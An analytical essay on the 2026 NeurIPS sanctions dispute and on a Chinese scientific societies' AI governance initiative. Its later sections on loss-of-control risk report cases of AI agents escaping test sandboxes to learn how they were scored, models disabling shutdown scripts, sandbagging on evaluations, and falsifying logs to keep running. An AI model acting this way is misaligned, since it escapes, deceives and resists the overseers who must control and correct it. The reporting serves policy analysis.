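According to NeurIPS, this was an administrative error, and good evidence supports this. The organisers corrected the rule within four days, and the part they dropped was never a legal requirement. They had nothing obvious to gain from excluding Huawei, which had sponsored the conference in the past, according to Reuters. The organising committee, which runs each year's meeting, said it was "particularly saddened" by the foundation's miscommunication. Its 2026 members included researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Even the corrected page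 contains a similar mistake, placing OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

In its apology, NeurIPS mainly blamed a wrong link, but the original text was also too broad, because it excluded "sanctioned institutions" without saying which sanctions. On 26 March, a day after the federation's call for a boycott, NeurIPS was still defending the rule as a legal requirement. The protest clearly made the organisers review the rule, or at least review it sooner. The Chinese bodies had leverage because NeurIPS depends on reviewers it cannot replace quickly. In 2025 it relied on more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee them), many of them probably Chinese. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the correction was due to Chinese pressure and how much to the lawyers and the foreign critics.

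The Chinese bodies objected to the mistake, but also to a forum for the whole field applying one country's sanctions at all, which the correction did not change. If the Treasury moved Huawei to the SDN list, NeurIPS would have to exclude Huawei again, whatever its organisers or reviewers thought. Chinese researchers also have little say in the foundation. Its 2025 board had no member from a mainland Chinese institution, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, although China supplies a large share of the papers.

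Some scientists outside China shared this concern. Tan Zhi Xuan welcomed the correction but still disliked a world in which academic publishing is "subject to unilateral U.S. control". Roudi and the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter that they would favour moving conferences out of the United States. Holding NeurIPS abroad would not be enough, as the Sydney meeting shows. The foundation would also have to move, and any new host country would have its own laws. China would be an awkward choice for anyone who wants to keep politics out, given CAST's political controls on conferences.

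NeurIPS's explanation of why Huawei was excluded for four days is therefore convincing, and the Chinese complaint is right about who can exclude the company in future. CAST's objection to the reach of American law was stronger than its accusation that the organisers had shown "political sycophancy", for which there is no evidence.

### From the apology to the opening in Sydney

In April, The Wire China reported that CAST was continuing its boycott despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told the magazine that many colleagues would not submit papers, for fear that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was still undecided. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee,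 wrote on social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

Authors had little time to wait for the dispute to be settled. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers, less than six weeks after the apology.

It is unclear whether CAST or the federation later withdrew its measures, as neither is known to have announced doing so. The April report is the last firm news of CAST's position. The federation may never have carried out its threat to delist the conference. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's copy of the federation's recommended list for 2026, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, still gives NeurIPS the top rank, A, but the copy is undated and may predate the dispute.

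The Chinese share of papers would be the best measure of the boycott, and the 2025 baseline is fairly clear. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 for AI World, a project that maps the field. They found that China had become the largest contributing region to NeurIPS and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the leading institution.

The percentages are less certain. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives mainland institutions 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which looks too low for the largest contributor. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that at ICLR 2026, another of the three main conferences, Chinese institutions made up about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary (poster) papers, against about 30% for American ones. It calls these results consistent with NeurIPS 2025. The Economist estimated that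 about half of the 2025 NeurIPS papers involved researchers with a Chinese academic background, a broader measure that includes people who studied in China and now work abroad.

No comparable figure for NeurIPS 2026 has turned up, so it is not yet possible to say whether the Chinese share fell. The conference, which opened in Sydney on 6 December with smaller meetings to follow in Atlanta and Paris, kept growing. Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) counts 7,896 main-track papers, about 49% more than the 5,290 accepted the year before, and some 35,000 attendees. That growth is hard to reconcile with a complete Chinese withdrawal, but it is compatible with a smaller Chinese share. Liu Tieyan became the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

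Other conferences offer only indirect evidence. Chinese papers, led by those from Tsinghua and Peking University, dominated ICML, the third main conference, in July, according to NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), but researchers had submitted them in January, two months before the dispute. IJCAI, an older international AI conference that the China Computer Federation had downgraded in its catalogue, is a more useful comparison. The downgrade did not reduce Chinese submissions, according to the technology site Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, which suggests that Chinese researchers do not simply follow the federation's rankings. Leiphone reports that trouble getting visas kept many of those authors away from the meeting.

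## What the initiative of 13 April 2026 says

The 16 societies published their initiative 17 days after NeurIPS apologised. It has a preamble, five headings and a closing paragraph, and is about a thousand words long in English. CAST released the text in Chinese, followed by an English translation. The two versions differ in several places, including the title.

### The title

The Chinese title, 全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议, literally translates as "Initiative of Scientific Societies on Global AI Governance". The official English title instead refers to a single "Global Science and Technology Society".

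The translator used the singular "society" throughout. In the preamble, "the science and technology society" is the "core force" behind AI research. An English reader could take the phrase to mean one organisation or the scientific community at large, but the Chinese word, 社团, means associations like the ones that signed.

Some coverage of the initiative was inaccurate. CoinGeek, a blockchain news site, reported that the call "gave rise to the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance". It also wrote that the groups were urging the government to act, though the initiative contains no request to the Chinese government. *Chinese Science Groups Champion Global AI Governance and Oppose Tech Hegemony* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Nemko Digital, has an accurate headline, but its web address contains "16 nations" instead of 16 societies.

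### The preamble

Much of the preamble states Chinese government policy. After two sentences on the opportunities and challenges of AI, the societies write that China has always given equal weight to development and security, and credit it with the 2023 government initiative. They then write that China promotes an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system, the slogan that made the headlines. Xinhua and Jiang both reported this as the societies' own demand, which is a reasonable summary because the societies clearly agree with the policy. The societies never explain what such a system would look like.

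CAST's introductory note, written for Chinese readers, contains almost the same sentence about policy, with "our country" (我国) in place of "China". The initiative was evidently written for foreign readers as well.

The societies then call themselves the core force in researching AI, spreading ideas about it and putting it into practice, and say their mission is to build consensus on governance. This overstates their role, since companies and universities do most of the research, while the societies mainly run meetings, journals and awards.

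### What the societies ask for

Chinese official prose often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and almost no sentence under the initiative's five headings has one. The initiative lists things to encourage, strengthen or oppose, and readers have to work out who should do them. English needs a subject, so the translator supplied "we", usually as "we should", which makes the signatories seem to take on more in English than in Chinese. The initiative identifies who should act only in its closing paragraph, which is about scientific societies. The English version uses "will" only once, in a promise to "strengthen discussions" on research ethics, academic integrity and scientific culture.

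Under the first heading, on benefit, the societies ask AI researchers to take human wellbeing as their guiding principle and to respect differences between countries' histories, cultures, social systems and paths of development. They also appeal to "humanity's common values" without saying what these are. The Cyberspace Administration of China's translation of the 2023 government initiative lists them as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The most practical request is to collect and publicise replicable examples of AI helping the public. Outsiders could check whether a society had published such a collection, but not whether research in general served humanity.

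Under the second heading, on security, the societies ask researchers to keep AI under human control, submit their work to ethics review and study risks ranging from disinformation to loss of control.

The third heading, on fairness, is the most political. The societies support every country's right to take part equally in AI research and governance, and to choose policies that suit its own conditions. They oppose "technological hegemony", "academic barriers", exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable technological monopolies. They want data access, training and rule-making to better reflect the needs of developing countries and vulnerable groups, and propose joint research, joint training and shared platforms. The list does not include computing power, although a shortage of it is one of the main obstacles to AI research in poorer countries. The initiative has no numerical targets or reporting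 requirements, even though a society could easily report how many foreign students it had trained or which projects it had joined.

Under the fourth heading, on exchange, the societies propose regular contact between disciplines and with academic institutions, governments and international organisations. They want scientists to take part in work on risk, ethical norms and the mutual recognition of standards, under which one country accepts products or tests that meet another's standard. They also want to advance the creation of an international AI governance body within the UN framework. They say governance should rest on scientific research and factual evidence, but propose no procedure for settling disputes about the evidence. Scientists' participation in standards work would be fairly easy to check, because standards bodies usually publish their membership and results.

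Neither this heading nor the rest of the initiative mentions companies, though in 2023 the Chinese government had expressly welcomed companies, civil organisations and individuals to AI governance. The societies may have meant to include companies among the "diverse stakeholders". The omission still matters because companies build and run most of the largest AI models, and none of the initiative's requests is addressed to them.

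The fifth heading, on communication, covers the matters the societies have most control over. They want more public education about AI, including how far it has developed and what risks it carries. They also want stricter ethical checks in academic publishing, open sharing of results as far as intellectual property and data security allow, and a research integrity system with clear responsibilities. They promise to discuss how AI is changing science.

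The signatories include the China Editology Society of Science Periodicals, the journal editors' society, which may explain why so much of the initiative is about publishing. Scientific societies also run their own journals, and could require authors to disclose their use of AI or share their data. Anyone could then compare the journals' rules before and after April 2026. But the initiative does not call for any particular rule, so almost any tightening of the rules would count as following it.

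In its closing paragraph, the initiative calls on scientific societies to act together, increase international exchange and help build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy. It names no body to coordinate this and does not say how foreign societies could sign.

### Where the English departs from the Chinese

| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
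|---|---|---|
| 反对 | "strictly oppose" | oppose |
| 合理共享 | "equitable sharing" | reasonable sharing |
| 正确认知 | "accurately understand" | understand correctly |
| 审核 (in publishing) | "review" | vetting, checking |
| 安全 | "security" | safety or security |
| 最大公约数 | "broadest common ground" | greatest common divisor |

The English wording "strictly oppose" had the most effect, because Xinhua quoted the sentence in English and CoinGeek copied it from there. The Chinese text uses the plain verb "oppose", not the stock phrase 坚决反对 ("resolutely oppose"), so the line that foreign readers are most likely to have seen is stronger than the original. A Huanqiu report had used the stock phrase in March for the China Computer Federation's reaction to NeurIPS. Jiang, writing for China Daily, translates the initiative's verb as "opposes".

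"Equitable sharing" is also stronger than the Chinese, and Jiang again uses the more literal word. "Equitable" suggests that poorer countries have a fair claim to AI's benefits, whereas 合理 means "reasonable", so whoever holds a technology can argue that some limits are sensible.

The two changes under the communication heading are subtler. Guiding the public to a "correct" understanding implies that somebody has already decided which understanding is correct, and "accurately" mostly hides that implication. In publishing, "review" suggests peer review to an English reader, but 审核 can cover any check before publication, including a political one. Here it probably refers mainly to research ethics, which the rest of the sentence is about.

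"Broadest common ground" is a good translation of the Chinese term for "greatest common divisor", the largest number that divides every number in a set. Chinese officials use the term as a metaphor for the most that all sides can agree on.

The initiative does not state whether the Chinese or the English version prevails if they conflict. CAST's statement on NeurIPS funding, issued two weeks earlier, noted that the Chinese was authentic and the English only for reference. The same rule is sensible here, as the Chinese is almost certainly the original.

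### What came from the government's 2023 text

The translator seems to have worked with the official English version of the 2023 government initiative at hand. Phrases such as "increasing the wellbeing of humanity" appear in both, and the last words of the 2026 text closely follow the second paragraph of the 2023 one. The main similarities and differences are:

| Subject | 2023 government initiative | Initiative of April 2026 |
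|---|---|---|
| Slogan | "Open, fair, and efficient" mechanisms | An "open, fair, inclusive, and effective" system |
| Equality | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Equal right to take part in AI research and governance |
| What the authors oppose | Exclusive groups, technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures" | Technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive "small circles", unreasonable technological monopolies |
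| What people should be able to review, monitor and trace | AI technologies | Research integrity and the spread of results |
| Public education, research integrity, publishing | Not mentioned | A heading of their own |
| National sovereignty | Suppliers must respect it | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | Countries should be prudent and responsible | Not mentioned |
| Supply chain | Opposes disrupting it | Not mentioned, and nothing on chips |

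"Efficient" and "effective" translate the same Chinese word, so "inclusive" (包容) is the only real addition to the slogan. The slogan lacks that word in both the Foreign Ministry's 2023 Chinese text and the copy in *Contribution by China* (2025), which the Chinese government gave to a UN commission. The societies therefore credit China with a slightly newer slogan than the one in the document they cite.

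The addition had precedents. China's 2024 UN resolution called for an "inclusive" business environment. Three weeks before the initiative, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, told a government-run forum in Beijing that AI should follow a path of inclusive development. According to the summary in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理：挑战与合作专题研讨会* (2026), he said this meant, among other things, turning AI from something one country or company enjoys alone into a global public good.

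The societies mostly took general principles from the government and applied them to academic life. The clearest example is the phrase "reviewed, monitored, and traced". In 2023 it described trustworthy AI technology, and a developer would have had to open its systems to inspection to meet that standard. The 2026 initiative uses it to describe trustworthy scholarship, a standard that journals and universities can act on but that requires nothing of AI developers.

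Some of the omissions are easy to explain. Computer scientists have no special authority on national sovereignty, and scientific societies can do little about the supply of chips. The omission of military AI is harder to explain, since scientists elsewhere have often campaigned on it and one of the signatories, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, works in a field with clear military uses. The societies also left out the government's warning against bias on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and gender, although such bias is a standard subject of AI research.

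Neither document has deadlines or measurable targets. The societies say they want to build "global academic consensus", but no foreign national academy or learned society had signed the initiative when they published it. Three signatories have international names, but they also belong to CAST's system.

### "Technological hegemony", "academic barriers" and "small circles"

The societies do not define these terms or name a country, but Chinese officials and scholars use them often enough to make the targets fairly clear.

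"Technological hegemony" (技术霸权) means using a lead in technology to dominate other countries. The main target is the United States, above all its export controls on chips and its pressure on other governments over which technology to buy. China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, objected to such pressure in July 2026, saying that countries have a right to choose their own AI products and should not be coerced into taking sides, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中方：《全球人工智能治理倡议》助各國共享紅利* (2026). Other countries could make the same complaint about any dominant supplier, including a Chinese one.

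"Academic barriers" (学术壁垒) is the newest of the three in this context and does not appear in the 2023 text. It most naturally refers to conferences and publishers excluding people because of sanctions. The fullest statement of the grievance is Wang Feiyue's *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (2026), an opinion piece published on Huanqiu at the end of March. Wang heads the supervisory board of the Chinese Association of Automation, which signed the initiative. He treats the NeurIPS rule as part of a pattern that began with IEEE's restriction on Huawei reviewers in 2019. He also alleges that in 2025 NeurIPS rejected a paper by Russian scholars after accepting it.

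Wang also points to leaks of confidential data during peer review for two other 2026 conferences. One exposed reviewers' identities at ICLR, and the other exposed authors' identities at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. He writes that more than 70% of the affected ACL papers came from Chinese institutions, and he finds it suspicious that Chinese scholars suffered most in both cases. This part of his argument is weak, because he also says that Chinese scholars supply the largest share of papers and reviews at these conferences, so an accidental leak would probably affect them most too. The organisers of both conferences blamed a fault in OpenReview, the software they shared.

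Wang argues more broadly that China depends too much on foreign-run conferences and journals. For years, Chinese universities judged researchers by their papers at Western-run conferences, which gave the organisers power over Chinese careers. Wang now also worries about AI models, which need scientific papers as training material. He compares these papers to grain that China has planted in other people's fields and must buy back, and asks what Chinese models would be trained on if the owners cut off access. He wants China to build its own conferences and journals and to control how it evaluates research.

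In the initiative, the societies call for more international exchange and never mention academic self-reliance. The two aims can coexist, because strong Chinese conferences could welcome foreigners. But taken literally, "academic barriers" would also cover some of CAST's own rules, such as requiring approval before inviting a foreign speaker. Refusing to recognise papers because of the conference that accepted them is arguably a barrier too.

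"Small circles" (小圈子) are groups of like-minded countries that make rules or share technology among themselves. The Chinese government objected to "exclusive groups", the same idea, in 2023, and China's UN ambassador used the term "small circles" about AI in 2024. In CCTV's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says China has consistently supported cooperation beyond small circles. The targets are probably the G7 and American technology alliances, though the societies may also mean others.

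The fourth thing the societies oppose is "unreasonable technological monopolies". This is milder than the government's wording in 2023, when it opposed disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies of any kind. Under the societies' wording, a company could argue that its monopoly was reasonable because it came from better research or a valid patent.

### Did the NeurIPS dispute prompt the initiative?

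The timing suggests a connection, since the societies published their text while the quarrel was still recent and CAST's funding ban was in force. At least three of them had protested in their own names: the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association of Automation and, according to Wang, the Chinese Institute of Electronics.

Some of the vocabulary also matches. In March CAST complained that NeurIPS "pollutes the academic ecosystem", as Tang reported, and in April the societies called for a fair and open "global academic ecosystem". In its protest, the federation named openness, inclusiveness, equality and cooperation as the core values of academic exchange. All four also appear in the initiative, but they are so common in Chinese official writing that the overlap means little.

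Xinhua linked the initiative to the boycott by ending its report with a paragraph on the boycott and the complaint that NeurIPS had politicised academic exchange. It did not say that the dispute had caused the initiative. CAST reposted the report on its English website the next day. According to CoinGeek, the societies' main argument was that fair AI development is possible only if politics does not interfere with science. The initiative does not contain this argument or mention sanctions, NeurIPS or the politicisation of science.

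That omission is the best evidence against a direct link. If the societies had mainly wanted to answer NeurIPS, they could have asked conferences to judge papers only on quality, or governments to exempt peer review from sanctions. They did not even repeat the government's older objection to "unilateral coercive measures" such as sanctions. CAST was specific when it wanted to put pressure on a conference in March, and its statement named the event, the date and the money.

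Most of the initiative is also unrelated to the dispute. Without the words "academic barriers", it would still be a coherent text on wellbeing, risk, poorer countries, public education and publishing, much of which follows policy from 2023. The section on publishing concerns research integrity and contains no demand for access to foreign conferences.

Researchers in China had issued similar statements before the quarrel began. One was *研究者在人工智能发展与治理中的角色与职责* (2025), which a new international AI research network published at a conference of scientific organisations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented it. The network asked researchers to be neutral and responsible, take part in policy-making, improve public understanding and guard ethical boundaries. The 2026 initiative covers many of the same topics but has no foreign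 partner.

The dispute therefore probably influenced the wording, and perhaps the date, of a text that the societies had other reasons to write. It is almost certainly why they added "academic barriers" to the older complaints about hegemony and exclusive groups. The first UN dialogue on AI governance, due in July, may also have influenced the date, since it gave Chinese bodies a reason to set out their views in spring. It is not known when drafting began. A draft from before 23 March, when NeurIPS published its rule, would largely settle how much the dispute influenced the text.

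### Comments at the release

When the initiative came out, Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies technology policy, told Xinhua that scientific groups have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. In the release that Digital Watch summarised, he said that governance was not keeping up with the technology, that the gap in capabilities between countries was widening and that broad agreement was hard to reach.

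Liang had been making the first of these points for more than a year. Tsinghua University's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), a summary of an article for China Daily, already argued that existing institutions could not keep pace with increasingly capable and autonomous AI models. The summary lists him as deputy head of the university's institute for international AI governance, whereas Digital Watch calls him the institute's director.

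Cui Yong, a specialist in computer networks, raised three problems with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. It is unclear who is responsible when a machine makes a decision on its own. Criminals can use agents, for example in telephone and online fraud. And when agents from different countries connect, they may leak personal data across borders.

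These comments went beyond the initiative, which does not mention agents. But CADE reported that the initiative addresses risks linked to agents, apparently mixing its text with Cui's remarks. Cui's third problem is also more technical than anything the societies wrote, because solving it would require common rules for how agents identify themselves and exchange data.

On 17 July 2026, China's internet regulator and other organisations proposed an international initiative on trust and connections between agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The proposal covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety. There is no sign that Cui's remarks led to it, but it is much closer to his concerns than the text he was commenting on.

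## The initiative's safety clause and the risks it names

The initiative addresses danger under the second of its five headings, titled "Upholding Security and Preventing Risks" in the official English translation. This section has three long sentences in Chinese and six in English.

### "Safety", "security" and human control

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, which English-speaking AI researchers usually keep apart. For them, safety is about harm that a system does by itself, for example by pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Security is about people who attack, steal or misuse a system, and the word also suggests national security. The initiative's translator chose "security" every time, and "safety" never appears in the English text.

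This makes the clause look more concerned with hackers and state interests than it is. Most of what the societies discuss in it, such as human control and self-replication, would be called AI safety in English. The English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety" for the same Chinese word, even though TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

"Safety" alone would be too narrow, however, because the committee worries both about models that refuse a user's instructions and about attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes banned political content. "Control" is also broad. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political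 control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

The first sentence of the clause makes 安全 (safety or security) the minimum requirement for AI research and governance. In the official English, the societies add that AI must always remain "under human control", the phrase used in the 2023 government initiative. In the looser Chinese version, they ask that "technological development" stay within a range that humans can control (人类可控范围). Read literally, this applies to the course of the technology as a whole and requires only that control be possible.

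### Ethics review in 2026

In the second sentence, the societies ask researchers to put "ethics first" at every stage of their work and to make ethics review standard and routine. (The English version clumsily translates 常态化, "making routine", as "normalization".) In an ethics review, a committee examines a research project and can approve, change or refuse it.

China already had general rules for this. The *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology, CAST and eight other bodies issued in 2023, cover AI as well as medicine and the life sciences. They require a second check by outside experts for three kinds of AI project:

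- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt

Rules written specifically for AI followed on 2 April 2026, eleven days before the initiative. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition. An institution may have an outside service centre do the review instead. Certain high-risk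 projects also need a second review, by experts, which a service centre may do only if it didn't do the project's first review.

How strict this will be depends on the details. In the spring, two technical institutes announced plans for supporting standards on how to assess ethical risks, how committees should work and what skills reviewers need.

The societies' request therefore added no new duty for universities and companies. Societies can, however, add expertise that a committee at a single university may lack. They could train reviewers, write sample questions for their own discipline, or have their journals refuse papers that come without proof of review. They can also publish voluntary "group standards". In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies play a similar role by publishing collections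 of cases, passing on incident notices, and developing group standards that might later become national ones. The initiative contains no proposal this specific.

Review before a project starts also suits some risks better than others. A committee can tell from a proposal whether the researchers plan to use private data, but not easily whether a model will behave unexpectedly during training or testing. To review the more dramatic risks in the clause, the committee would need the researchers to come back with results.

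### The two groups of risk

The third sentence lists the risks, starting with a group the societies call 现实风险, "real" or present risks: misuse of algorithms, the spread of disinformation, privacy leaks and manipulation of models. The last item probably refers to attackers who tamper with a model, for instance by adding false data to its training material, though the Chinese phrase could also refer to models that manipulate people.

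The second group, "potential systemic risks", consists of loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape. Loss of control, the broadest of the three, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The other two make this more likely, because a system that has copied itself may keep running after its operators switch off the original, and one that escapes the computing environment meant to confine it can act where they are not watching. The societies ask researchers to "focus on" both groups and to explore ways to assess, monitor and jointly prevent such risks.

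Self-replication had been in official guidance since 9 September 2024, when the standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* to put the 2023 government initiative into practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides this work, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence. Much of the wording in the following table comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

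| Date | Text | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| April 2026 | The initiative | Loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape as "potential systemic risks" |
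| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk; users keep the final decision |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference | A call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Loss of control over agents as a "prominent" risk; models that resist shutdown or break out of tests |

The societies mostly kept the parts of the official scenario that engineers can test. A laboratory can check whether a model copies itself or escapes a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The societies left out self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test, and the idea of AI competing with humans for control. The phrase "autonomous escape" is closest to the wording of a commentary about version 2.0 on the regulator's website, which mentions "AI breaking loose" and risks to human survival.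 *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also finds growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, and concern about the abuse of open-source models.

Loss of control reached the top of the Party in January 2026, when Xi raised it at a Politburo study session in a discussion of future technologies in general. Arcesati considers Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July the first known time he applied the idea specifically to AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 put that passage into version 3.0 almost word for word.

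The committee drafted version 3.0 with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The main change relevant to the societies' list is that some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical. The committee now says that models' ordinary weaknesses include the possibility that they take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their capabilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, underperformed on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, it warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that the speed and direction of this improvement could exceed human foresight and control.

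### Evidence on escape and self-replication

The last of those reports fits a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

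The barriers between the agents and the barriers around them both failed, at one of the world's best-resourced AI companies. An interest in their test results was enough to motivate the agents, without any hostile goal or plan to seize power. The UN scientific panel made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report from a local Chinese broadcaster.

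Chinese models have the same problem. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. In both cases, AI systems acted outside the limits of a test. Most readers would take "escape" to mean something more, that a model moved itself to another computer and kept running there.

The best-known experiment on self-replication was done in China, at Fudan University. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe telling two openly available models to copy themselves. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Because the researchers gave the instruction, the experiment showed that the models could replicate, but not that they would do so unprompted. Far more capable models have appeared since.

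Other Chinese studies test how AI agents behave under pressure. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, as summarised by Concordia AI, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight had misalignment rates above 65%. Agents that perceived a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. In *AutoControl Arena*, a team at Fudan found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate.

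Leading Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which can spread without escaping because people can download them. The societies do not address this difficulty. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

### What the clause leaves out

The societies set no threshold for unacceptable risk. They name no tests, do not ask anyone to report incidents and give no conditions for stopping an experiment. Endorsing the clause would not have required OpenAI to cancel the July evaluation.

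Chinese researchers had already written a much firmer document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. It covers loss of control as well as misuse, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. If it crosses that line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment, and if it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested models that summer and found none over a red line. Most were also below the yellow line for self-replication, but some reasoning models had crossed it.

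That framework is also voluntary, and a developer could set the lines high enough to avoid crossing them. But it lets outsiders ask whether a company ran the tests, what it found and what it did next. Repeated testing also shows when old results no longer hold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter's index of its reports, records rapid changes in results from the consultancy's own monitoring platform. In May 2026, the consultancy found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

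Official guidance falls between the initiative and the Shanghai framework. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Under version 3.0, developers should grade risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment, then choose measures to match. None of this is binding law, but in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a "ruler" that regulators can measure companies against.

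Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, told CCTV News in September that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The computing and cryptography societies among the 16 have members who could design such tests.

A thousand-word appeal from 16 very different societies could not realistically have contained technical thresholds. Naming the risks may still have some value inside China. A researcher seeking funding or a conference session for work on self-replication can now cite a text that CAST organised, and a sceptical department head will find it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

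### Real concern or diplomatic signalling?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argues that Chinese statements should be taken seriously and that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. In July 2023, before the government initiative, China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Some of China's most prominent scientists go further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned of human extinction and signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners in Beijing, but the statements it collects are public and span several years.

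Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers China's willingness to make and keep robust international safety commitments "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in China, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

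Events in September 2026 gave the sceptics more evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI that also described a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. China's foreign ministry sharply rebuked him (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*) and dismissed his proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month Xi told his American hosts that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to a slowdown. President Trump did not want one either, so the outcome shows the limits of both governments' concern.

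Version 3.0 can support either reading. TC260 discusses loss of control at length, but calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Its list of safety risks also includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, the government's usual complaint against the United States. The committee published the framework in Chinese and English, so it presumably wrote for foreign readers as well as Chinese engineers.

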